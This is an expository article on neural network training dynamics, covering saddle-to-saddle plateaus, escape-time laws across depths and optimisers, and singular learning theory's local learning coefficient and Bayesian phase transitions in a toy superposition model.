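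v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

The table compares it with exponential growth, dv/dt = v, for two units that start 20% apart.

| Growth rule | Starting values | Time when the larger reaches 1 | Size of the smaller at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| dv/dt = v | 0.01 and 0.008 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| dv/dt = v | 0.0001 and 0.00008 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| dv/dt = v² | 0.01 and 0.008 | 99 | 0.04 |
| dv/dt = v² | 0.0001 and 0.00008 | 9,999 | 0.0004 |

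If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008 and grow exponentially at the same rate, the smaller stays 20% behind. If they follow dv/dt = v² instead, the larger is 26 times the size of the smaller when it reaches 1, or about 2,500 times if both start 100 times smaller. The equation would send the larger unit to infinity at time 100, or at time 10,000 with the smaller start, but in a network its growth slows as it fits its share of the data and the error shrinks. The other units are still near zero, and the same process then repeats among them on the remaining error.

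Linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention that uses a head's raw scores, belongs to this class. Its response is quadratic because each score is a product of the head's "query" and "key" weights. Zhang and colleagues show that when one unit has reached a size of about 1, the others are still about as small as they were at the start. Their derivation covers networks with a single output and assumes that the relevant data matrix is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

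In the linear case, each learned component is spread across all the neurons. In the quadratic case, the weights of a few units grow while the rest stay near zero, which makes it easier to locate what the network has learned or to remove unused parts. The two cases also respond differently to changes in width and data, because the data separate the modes in the linear case, while the random initialization separates the units in the quadratic case.

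Attention in actual language models also applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A softmax head with zero query and key weights therefore averages all positions equally instead of outputting zero. Zhang and colleagues simulated one such model, but their analysis of the two mechanisms doesn't cover it.

### What "simpler" means

In this framework, a simple function is one that a few units can compute, so the meaning depends on the architecture:

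| Architecture | What grows during training |
|---|---|
| Linear network | the rank of the input-output table |
| ReLU network | the number of kinks, the places where the function changes slope abruptly |
| Convolutional network | the number of kernels in use |
| Self-attention | the number of heads in use |

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of two-layer network, with 10 or 50 units each, on small tasks that required two units. All six paused at a solution that one unit could express, then reached a solution that needed two. They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The loss dropped twice, first as the largest singular value of the first-layer weights grew and then as the second did, while the third stayed close to zero.

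This measure of simplicity has little to do with how simple a task seems to a person. A single squaring neuron computes x² exactly, while a ReLU network can only approximate it and needs more kinks for a closer approximation. The number of units also doesn't measure how useful each one is, so a small increase in effective width could in principle greatly change what the network can do.

### What Zhang and colleagues prove, and where tanh fails

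The results on fixed points and invariant manifolds are theorems about gradient flow that hold for networks of any depth. The theorem on directions and the derivation for quadratic units apply to two-layer networks and to simplified equations that are accurate only while the weights being recruited are small. The claim that training then stays near a manifold, reaches the next saddle and repeats the process rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations. Nobody has worked out how close to a manifold the weights must be to reach a fixed point on it before drifting away.

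Even for linear networks, the argument doesn't determine which saddle comes next. A network that could learn ten modes has 120 saddles at which it has learned exactly three. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether their list of fixed points is complete. If it were, every plateau would mean that the network was computing something a narrower network could compute.

They conjecture that units with a cubic or higher-order response separate at least as strongly as quadratic units, that ReLU networks separate by direction as linear networks do, and that the order of a layer's response also predicts its behaviour inside deep networks.

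Tanh networks show why small starting weights are not enough to produce saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so early training pulls all the neurons into the same direction, just as in a linear network. In a linear or ReLU network, neurons with proportional weights act as one. This isn't true of tanh neurons, because doubling the signal doesn't double the response. For example, tanh(2) is 0.96, while twice tanh(1) is 1.52. Aligned tanh neurons of different sizes therefore don't act as a single neuron, and nothing keeps them aligned once their signals grow. Training doesn't guide the network towards the one-unit saddle, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli similarly warned that the agreement they saw for tanh probably depended on the problem.

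A small change to the activation function restores the stages. If each neuron outputs x·tanh(x), where x is its input signal, its response near zero is quadratic, so one unit grows faster than the others. The remaining units stay nearly inactive, and inactivity is an invariant state for this function. In simulation, this network moved from saddle to saddle.

### Predicting the order of recruitment

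Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the same picture into an algorithm for two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones, and alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would correlate best with the remaining error. The algorithm adds up this correlation over time, and the first neuron whose total reaches a threshold, set by its starting size, becomes active.
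2. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start again from where they were.

The division works because a dormant neuron turns much faster than it grows. While it turns, it has almost no effect on the output, so it does not affect the other dormant neurons. The loss plateaus during the first step and drops during the second. An active neuron can also become dormant again, as coefficients did in the diagonal networks of Pesme and Flammarion.

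Diagonal linear networks are the only case in which Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing starting weights. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they conjecture an explicit formula for when and in what order the network learns each component. Unlike the mode equation, the formula covers correlated inputs. At each step, the network would learn the strongest mode of what the best fit so far leaves unexplained. Simulations agreed well with the formula, including when the input correlations were not aligned with the task.

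Their most detailed nonlinear example is modular addition, in which the sum of two numbers wraps around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. Each input number, from 0 to 19, was encoded as a fixed pattern of 20 values shifted that many places, and the network had to output the pattern shifted by the sum. The pattern was a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, the loss starts at 6.56, falls to 1.56 when the network learns the strongest wave, then falls to 0.31 and finally to 0 as it learns the other two. Weaker waves take longer to learn. For dormant neurons of a given size, the lower bound on the time before the network learns the next wave is eight times as long if that wave is half as strong. The simulated network learned the waves in order of strength, and its 18 neurons ended up in three groups, each tuned to one wave.

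In this example, each drop in the loss comes from a group of neurons. Kunin and colleagues prove that six neurons are enough to completely remove a wave's contribution to the loss, and their calculation assumes that the whole group becomes active at once. They prove which directions the dormant neurons turn toward and what loss remains after each wave, but they don't prove that gradient flow follows the full sequence. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise and that their framework covers only two-layer networks.

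### Attention heads and the rank of their weights

The same algorithm applies to linear attention trained on in-context regression. Each input in this task is a list of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, which changes from input to input, and the network must use the pairs to predict one missing value. Kunin and colleagues found that each newly active head learns the direction in which the inputs vary most, excluding directions that active heads have already learned. The algorithm reproduced the loss levels derived in an earlier analysis, and its numerical predictions closely matched training.

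*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adsera et al., 2023) reports that the rank of the change in a transformer's weight matrices since the start of training rises step by step. The proof covers a simplified model with small starting weights and diagonal weight matrices, so every coordinate has its own separate weights. It uses induction to show that if the network is close to the predicted point at the end of one stage, it will be close to the next predicted point at the end of the following stage. Some of the weights shrink first, and one changes sign before they grow again. Experiments showed the rise in rank without the diagonal restriction as well.

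*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) follows individual heads past the first saddle, where they have learned the strongest positional pattern (which earlier positions to attend to). One head then breaks away, and its attention moves entirely to the second pattern. The proof requires a small initial push towards the second pattern and some nonzero attention on positions outside the first two patterns. In later phases, heads that have already specialized stay as they are, and the next head to break away comes from a group that still represents the strongest pattern. That group resembles the equal neurons described above, where several units act as one. The proof shows that each phase stays close to an idealized path for a limited time.

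### Deeper networks

For networks with more than two layers, most theorems cover only the saddle at zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analyse how a deep ReLU network leaves this saddle. As in the algorithm above, the weights settle on a direction while they are still tiny, then grow along it. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest such direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one, increasingly so with depth, and that the ReLU has less and less effect in those layers.

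The guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary depth because, even if its data-dependent constant is 1, the bound rules nothing out before about the 80th layer. Experiments showed a much stronger effect than the bound requires. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, every layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second appeared towards the end of training.

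Bantzis and colleagues also show that the early layers need not be rank one. Their example has eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with alternating signs, and a network with three layers of weights. When every layer has rank one, the escape speed is at most about 0.414, but a direction with a first layer of rank two reaches 0.5. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often in wider networks. They conjecture that the "bottleneck rank" of deep ReLU networks grows from one saddle to the next. This is the smallest number of values through which the network could pass all its information at some intermediate point. They have not shown that layers that are nearly rank one stay that way until the next saddle. In a linear network, this follows from an exact invariant manifold, but ReLU networks have only a weaker version of the property.

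Rawal and DeWeese analyze the first escape in deep networks with one output and smooth activation functions such as tanh, trained on a target that is a sum of several nonlinear features. When its weights are near zero, such a network responds to the target almost linearly, so it can detect only one combined direction, in which the features reinforce or cancel one another. All the features then start to grow together, in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix in advance. The first drop in the loss therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned one feature and postponed the others. The result requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, because otherwise the network has no such direction to follow.

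Akshay Kumar and Jarvis Haupt come closest to analyzing later saddles in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. They study deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The saddles they consider are ones where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights stay small and settle into a direction. In simulations, the network then moved to another saddle of the same kind, with more neurons active. Their training method, Neuron Pursuit, imitates this process by starting with one neuron per layer, training the network, adding a neuron with chosen weights and training again. The method shows that a network can learn by adding neurons one at a time, but it doesn't show that ordinary training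 does so.

Even the most recent work doesn't prove that a deep nonlinear network leaving one saddle comes close enough to the next one for the argument to start again. Martin and colleagues prove the full sequence, but only for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs. They also prove that every intermediate stop in those networks is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. In deeper networks, the saddle at zero can have no downward curvature, so the standard theory of how gradient descent leaves saddles doesn't apply. Rawal and DeWeese, who revised their paper in September 2026, analyze this flatter kind of saddle, but they follow the network only through its first escape.

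## What makes a plateau long, short or absent

The same network can learn in steps or smoothly, depending on how training starts. Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for learning in steps. First, the starting weights must lie close to an invariant manifold on which the network behaves like one too narrow to fit the data. Second, when the network leaves a saddle, it must stay close to a manifold on which it has only a few more effective units. Large random weights fail the first condition because they almost never lie near such a manifold, and tanh networks fail the second.

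Some tasks can't produce several steps, no matter how training starts. A linear network with a single output needs only one hidden unit to represent any function it can learn, so its only saddle is the one at zero.

### From small starting weights to the lazy regime

Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks and linear self-attention models from random weights of different sizes. In both, the plateaus gradually shortened as the initialisation scale rose, because training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, so learning can be staged even when the loss curve has no clear steps.

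At the far end of this range is the lazy regime, in which the weights start so large that tiny changes can fit the data. In the two-weight network, suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0, with a target strength of 1. The output starts at zero, as it does at the saddle, but b grows at a rate proportional to a, which is now 10 instead of a tiny number. Training ends with b at about 0.1 and a at about 10.0005. Because a barely moves, the network behaves like a single layer of weights. The error shrinks exponentially from the first step, and there is no plateau.

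A wide network with large random weights trains without a plateau. Each weight moves a little, the internal features barely change, and the loss falls fastest at the start and more slowly later. The network still fits some patterns sooner than others, but all of them start to improve at once. It can also learn a worse solution. In experiments by Jacot and colleagues, only the networks that started from large weights failed to fill in the missing entries of a rank-1 table.

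The structure of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also gave linear networks large initial weights of low rank, plus a small random perturbation, which puts the network near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss dropped exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and then fell in steps separated by plateaus. When the initial weights already had the rank that the task required, the loss fell quickly and exponentially to the end. The network still finished with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning, so a smooth exponential loss curve does not prove that training was lazy.

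### Width and the strengths of the modes

Width and data affect linear networks and linear self-attention differently. The simulations used a task with three modes, where the strength of the nth mode was proportional to 1/n^κ. The strengths were 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 for κ = 1, and equal for κ = 0.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect | shorter plateaus |
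| Mode strengths closer together | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| Equal mode strengths | only the first plateau remains | plateaus are shorter but still present |

The two mechanisms described earlier explain these differences. In a linear network, differences in the modes' strengths separate the steps, and extra neurons don't change those strengths. In linear self-attention, the steps come from differences in the heads' starting sizes, so they remain even when the modes are equally strong.

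Extra heads shorten the plateaus because a larger random sample has a larger maximum and smaller gaps near the top. In the earlier equation dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at size v takes a time of about 1/v to become large. If the starting sizes are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of 10 units typically starts at about 0.015 and the next at 0.010, so they take off at times 65 and 100. Among 100 units, the top two start at about 0.025 and 0.021 and take off at times 40 and 47. The first wait shrinks by more than a third, and the gap between the two falls from 35 to about 7. This toy version ignores how the remaining error changes after the first unit becomes active, but the simulations also showed shorter plateaus with more heads. Zhang and colleagues used only 10 heads in their main attention example because 50 would have made the plateaus very short.

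In experiments on handwritten digits, the plateau between the two drops in the loss was longer when the digits were harder to tell apart. The mode that governs this second plateau has a strength of 3.90 for 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. In a two-layer linear network, the wait is inversely proportional to this strength, so separating 3 from 5 should take about 2.8 times as long. The strengths behind the first plateau were similar for the two pairs, at 4.20 and 4.62. The observed plateau lengths approximately matched those predicted from the strengths.

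### How long the first plateau lasts

Depth can lengthen the first plateau enormously, but only some layers contribute to this effect. Rawal and DeWeese considered deep networks with smooth activation functions in which each of the first r layers starts small and shrinks the signal by a factor of about ε, while the other layers pass it on at roughly full strength.

A chain of single weights shows the mechanism. Suppose that the first r weights all equal w and the others stay fixed. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights, so early in training

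dw/dt ∝ Γ·w^(r−1)

where Γ measures how strongly the inputs are correlated with the target. With one small layer, there is no other small weight to slow things down, and w grows at a constant speed. With two, growth is exponential. With three, w follows the same equation as the attention heads above, in which growth is proportional to the square of the current size. The time to leave the saddle then scales as follows, for Γ = 1:

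| Small layers r | Escape time grows as | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For other values of Γ, the entries scale as 1/Γ. The theorem gives each entry only up to a constant factor, which can differ between rows, so the table can compare starting scales within a row but cannot rank the rows exactly. The theorem describes the limit of small ε, so the entries for ε = 0.1 are rough.

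The total number of layers affects only the constant factor in the plateau's length. In a 50-layer network with two layers that start small, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε), as it does in a two-layer linear network. In a four-layer network whose layers all start small, it lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε².

Rawal and DeWeese prove this for nonlinear networks by adapting a rule that holds exactly for linear ones. In the two-weight network, a² − b² never changes, and in deeper linear networks the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers is also constant. This keeps the small layers growing together. Smooth nonlinear functions break the rule, but they are almost linear near zero, so the deviation stays negligible until the network has left the saddle. The layers that started at full size hardly change in that time.

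In their tests with up to six small layers, they used the run with the smallest starting scale to fix the unknown constant for each r, then predicted the escape times at the other scales, which agreed closely with the simulations. They also fixed the constant from a single setting on MNIST and predicted escape times on that dataset and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). These predictions also held for targets made from the images' actual class labels, and under ordinary gradient descent with finite steps and random batches. This is much better evidence than a match on synthetic data alone, but the law covers only the first escape. The small layers have grown by the time the network leaves the first saddle, so the calculation can't simply be repeated from there.

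### What leaves the saddle together

The signal Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target value and averaging over all examples. Each feature in the target contributes its own vector to this average, so Γ depends on the angles between features. Two features of equal strength at right angles give a Γ 1.41 times that of one alone. At 150 degrees, the same features give only 0.52 times, so the network should take 2.7 times as long to escape as it does at right angles. Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features and found the predicted slowdown. Across 18 conditions, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions from the sum of the features' separate strengths were off by 49%.

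A network with one output starts to learn all the features in its target together. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the target has two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 1. Throughout the escape, the network's overlap with the stronger feature stays about three times its overlap with the weaker. In the earlier linear network with two outputs and modes of the same strengths, by contrast, the stronger mode quickly outgrew the weaker. In simulations with three features, Rawal and DeWeese used the measured growth of one feature to predict the growth curves of the other two, without fitting those two curves.

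With several outputs, the signal is a matrix and can have several modes, so features can leave the saddle in separate steps. The networks in the digit experiments had two outputs, and the two drops in their loss are consistent with this. A network with one output might still learn in stages after the first escape, as it fits the nonlinear parts of the target.

When Γ is zero, the law no longer applies, and the wait depends on the number of inputs. Suppose that each of N inputs is randomly 1 or −1, and that the target is the product of three of them. No single input is correlated with the target, so the early gradient gives little indication of which three matter. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the "leap" of a target as the number of new inputs that a network must find at the same time. It conjectures that the computation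 needed grows roughly as N to the power of the leap, and at least as N². The product has a leap of three, so ten times as many inputs would need about a thousand times as much computation. If the target also contained the first input alone and the product of the first two, the leap would be one, because each term would add only one new input. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) derives a similar growth for a single neuron learning from unlabelled data that contains K hidden patterns. The neuron's initial overlap with the nearest pattern shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and the learning time grows as N²/log K if the patterns' values are distributed asymmetrically, or N³/(log K)² if they are symmetric.

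### Noise from random batches

One might expect the noise from random batches to knock a network off a saddle and so erase the plateaus, but in linear networks, as noted earlier, it only slows the learning of the modes. Corlouer and colleagues calculated the noise for aligned modes and found that its strength depends on how far learning has gone. In a two-layer network whose targets contain no errors, the noise along a mode is proportional to

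(learning rate / batch size) × u²(s − u)²

where u is the current strength of the mode and s its final strength. The noise is close to zero while the mode is absent and vanishes once the mode is complete, and at a saddle each mode is in one of these two states.

The slower learning appeared in a six-layer network with five modes, and the same qualitative pattern held in other runs where the weights were not exactly aligned or balanced. The theory predicts learning speed less well. In one comparison, training with random batches took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equations took about 30. If the targets contain random errors, the noise persists at the end of training, and each mode keeps fluctuating around its final strength.

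Corlouer and colleagues also point out that the noise peaks before a mode is complete, but this peak comes too late to give advance warning of a jump. In a two-layer network, the noise peaks when the mode is half learned, after the steepest fall in the loss, which the mode equation places at one-third learned.

### How close practical training comes

Standard initialisation rules choose the weights so that each layer roughly preserves the size of the signal. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, random weights of about 0.01 do this, because random contributions add up as the square root of their number. Weights that look tiny are therefore not necessarily small in the sense of the escape law, and a network initialised this way has no layers that count as small under that law. Normalisation layers rescale signals to a fixed size, so shrinking the weights just before one doesn't shrink the signal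 after it. The escape law was not derived for networks with normalisation layers.

Transformers also have residual, or skip, connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer linear and ReLU networks from small weights, with a skip connection around none, one or two of the middle layers. All of the networks learned in steps, but those with more layers bypassed learned faster. The bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew, so the network behaved like a shallower one. If the escape law carries over, bypassing two of four small layers would change the plateau's length from a multiple of 1/ε² to a multiple of log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, those factors are 10,000 and 4.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with skip connections might also become more complex by bringing whole layers into use. They note that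 this is consistent with large transformers keeping their performance after losing up to half of their deeper layers, given a little extra training.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may matter most. Plain gradient descent is slow near a saddle because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which is tiny there. Adam, which is widely used, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient still moves at nearly full speed. Muon, which developers now use for some models with billions of weights, rescales each weight matrix's update as a whole so that all the matrix's modes move equally fast.

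Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, analyse linear networks with balanced, aligned weights trained with an idealised Muon. The part of each layer that serves a mode grows at the same constant speed for every mode. In a two-layer network, a mode of strength s is therefore learned at about time √s, however small the starting weights. For the table with modes of strength 3 and 1, the weaker mode finishes at time 1 and the stronger at 1.73, the reverse of their order under gradient descent. The total squared error falls from 10 to 4 at time 1, then to 0, without levelling off near 1, so both plateaus disappear. Updates that use only the sign of each gradient give the same result when each mode has its own weights.

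Adam lies between these cases because it adds a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. For a mode of strength 1 and weights of 0.01, the gradient in a two-layer network is 0.01, far above the constant, so Adam moves at full speed. In a six-layer network the gradient is the product of five weights, 10⁻¹⁰, and Adam moves at only about 1% of full speed. The plateau of gradient descent can therefore return in deep networks with very small initial weights. Sabanayagam and Lucey find a similar effect for K-FAC, an optimiser that corrects its steps for the curvature of the loss. Pure K-FAC removes the slowdown but keeps the order of the modes. The damping term that users add for stability brings back the slow phase for modes below a certain strength.

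The optimiser's effect on plateaus does not determine which solution the network reaches. Under Muon, weak modes appear sooner, but a mode absent from the target also disappears in finite time, whereas gradient descent removes it ever more slowly. All of these calculations assume the full gradient and aligned modes.

Saddles may still matter in practice. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) reports that escaping saddles is a central difficulty in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. In diagonal linear networks, sign-based updates escape saddles more easily than gradient descent, which needs unrealistically large learning rates. Sign-based updates help when the gradient is small but points in a useful direction. When a network is learning the product of three inputs, the early gradient contains almost no information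 about direction, so larger steps would not help.

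## Singular learning theory and sudden changes of solution

The saddle-to-saddle account follows one network's weights through training and attributes plateaus to a gradient close to zero. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead explains sudden changes by considering how probable the data make every possible setting of the weights. As the data accumulate, the most probable settings can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one.

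### A probability for every setting of the weights

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights instead of choosing one. The probabilities assigned before seeing any data are called the prior. Each new example multiplies a setting's probability by the probability that a network with those weights gave to the example. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

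The loss in this theory is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the examples, as in the cross-entropy loss of language models. If one parameter setting has a loss 0.05 lower than another, it assigns about 5% more probability to a typical example. After 100 examples, it is about 150 times as probable as the other, if the two were equally probable beforehand.

In classical statistics there is one best parameter setting, and the posterior forms a bell curve around it that narrows as data accumulate. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, calls this the regular case and explains that models with layers generally fall outside it. Such models are called singular. For example, in the two-weight network with a target strength of 1, the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all compute the same function, so the best settings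 form a curve. Similarly, when two neurons have equal incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so many different outgoing weights give the same function.

### Valleys and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom a solution has. It is defined using the volume of all settings near the solution whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. For a single weight, this volume is just a length. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε, and the exponent is the LLC.

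For example, with a single weight w, a valley with loss w⁴ has a much flatter bottom than one with loss w².

| Tolerance ε | Width of the w² valley | Width of the w⁴ valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the quadratic valley becomes 10 times narrower and the quartic valley only about 3 times narrower. Their LLCs are ½ and ¼, respectively. Hoogland and colleagues point out that curvature does not distinguish the quartic valley from a completely flat direction, because both have zero curvature at the bottom.

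With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. Each weight that the data determine, with the loss rising quadratically around its best value, adds ½, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing. A regular model with d weights therefore has an LLC of d/2, and Watanabe shows that a singular model has a lower one, provided that the prior does not exclude its singular points. The two-weight network has an LLC of ½ instead of 1. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated error is halved.

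### When the posterior changes solution

To compare two solutions, we need the total posterior probability of all the settings around each. Suppose a solution has loss L and LLC λ, and the data contain n examples. Each example multiplies the probability of the best setting by about e^(−L), which gives e^(−nL) in all. Settings whose loss is higher by up to about 1/n keep a good part of that probability, and those with a much higher loss keep almost none. The volume of the surviving settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the region's total probability is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this total is the free energy:

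free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Watanabe proved the full formula under technical conditions. It has further terms that grow more slowly or not at all.

The loss term grows in proportion to the data, and the LLC term only logarithmically. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore have the lower free energy even though it fits worse. If a more complex solution has a loss lower by ΔL and an LLC higher by Δλ, the two free energies are equal when

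n / ln n = Δλ / ΔL

For a loss gap of 0.05 and an LLC gap of 45, the right-hand side is 900, and the critical sample size is about 8,100.

| Examples n | Complex solution's advantage in fit, 0.05n | Simple solution's advantage in volume, 45 ln n | Odds, complex to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 200.0 | 373.2 | 1 to 10⁷⁵ |
| 8,048 | 402.4 | 404.7 | 1 to 10 |
| 8,100 | 405.0 | 405.0 | 1 to 1 |
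| 8,152 | 407.6 | 405.3 | 10 to 1 |
| 12,000 | 600.0 | 422.7 | 10⁷⁷ to 1 |

After about 8,000 examples, the odds go from 1:10 to 10:1 within about 100 more. They rise with every example from about 900 onwards, but a solution with odds of 1 to 10⁷⁵ has no visible effect on the posterior's predictions. The weak mode in a linear network was similarly invisible while it grew.

The switch is this sharp because the LLC gap is large. By the same formula, its width as a fraction of the critical sample size is roughly 4.6/(Δλ(ln n − 1)), which is about 1% here. With a gap of 1 or 2, the switch is spread over a large part of the data collected so far.

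If a third solution lowered the loss by another 0.01 and raised the LLC by another 45, the posterior would move to it at about 48,600 examples. Watanabe calls a series of such moves the singular learning process. When the neglected terms are small, each move reduces the loss by less per unit of LLC than the one before. Watanabe notes that these jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

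### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume of low-loss weights directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the trained solution and record how far the loss rises. At each step, their sampler moves the weights a little down the gradient, pulls them back towards the trained values and adds random noise. The estimate is

LLC ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained weights)

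Noise of this kind raises the loss by an average of ½ (ln n)/n in a quadratic valley and ¼ (ln n)/n in a quartic valley, so the formula returns the LLC in both cases. With n = 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.05 in the loss gives an LLC of about 54.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which a theorem gives the exact LLC, and it estimated the LLC accurately. When they trained an image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), the estimated LLC fell and accuracy on new images rose. The true LLC is unknown for this classifier and most other networks, so they recommend comparing only the relative values of similar models. *From Global to Local*, a 2025 benchmark of samplers, also uses linear networks as the reference and reports that samplers that adapt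 the step size of each weight estimate the LLC better.

Estimating the LLC during training goes beyond the theory, which defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, because a network in the middle of training is not at one. The LLC also has no strict meaning at saddle points, where saddle-to-saddle dynamics slows down. Researchers must choose how strongly to pull the weights towards their trained values. If the pull is too weak, the weights can drift to a better solution, and the average loss can fall below the starting loss, making the estimate negative. A true LLC is never negative. Hoogland and colleagues, who use the LLC to divide the training of transformers into stages, obtained stable estimates only with a strong enough pull. Their loss also did not strictly have the form that the theory requires, because it scores overlapping pieces of the same text, but they found that this made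 little difference.

### The toy model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, so the network can store more inputs than it has hidden values, which is called superposition.

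The network has 18 weights. Each input has two, which form an arrow in the plane, and the other six are offsets added to the outputs. In the relevant solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon encodes five inputs and leaves out the sixth, and a hexagon encodes all six.

| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
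| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

In the plain pentagon, the sixth input's arrow and offset can vary within limits without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes the arrow's two coordinates and the offset, which adds 3 × ½ to the LLC.

Using only loss and LLC, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated a constant term from the prior, which favors small weights and therefore the pentagon, and this moved the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the actual posterior at different dataset sizes, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula can work with realistic amounts of data, at least for a network of 18 weights, but it also shows how much the neglected terms can matter. Because the LLC gap is only 1.5, the predicted odds take about 250 examples to go from 1:10 to 10:1,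 so the switch is much more gradual than in the example above.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent on small random batches from a fixed set of 1,000 examples. To make jumps easier to see, they started some runs near a four-cornered solution with a high loss. The loss stayed flat while the weights were near one of the known polygons, then dropped as they moved to another. Fewer than a third of the 30 runs in one set made such a jump, but in every jump the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. The LLC estimates were negative for the most degenerate polygons, though they still ranked the solutions correctly.

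The Bayesian posterior and gradient descent jump between the same family of encodings, but they don't make the same jumps. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest switch in the posterior. By their formula, the odds at 1,000 examples are already about 1,700 to 1 in favor of the hexagon. Gradient descent did go from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant guess, although by the formula, the plain version is more probable until about 1,600 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a jump in the posterior may be missing from training because the two solutions lie far apart or a high loss barrier separates them.

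The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is a weaker proposed link between training and the posterior. It states that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between those two solutions at some sample size. Calculations supported this for all the observed jumps except two, for which the result was inconclusive. In those two cases, the posterior would switch at a small sample size, where the formula used in the calculations is least reliable.

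### From the posterior to gradient descent

A training run has one setting of the weights at a time, and its steps are not the same as examples. Solutions switch in the formula because n grows, but n stayed at 1,000 in the superposition runs while the number of steps grew. The critical sample size of 8,100 therefore does not predict the step at which a network would change its solution, or how many steps the change would take.

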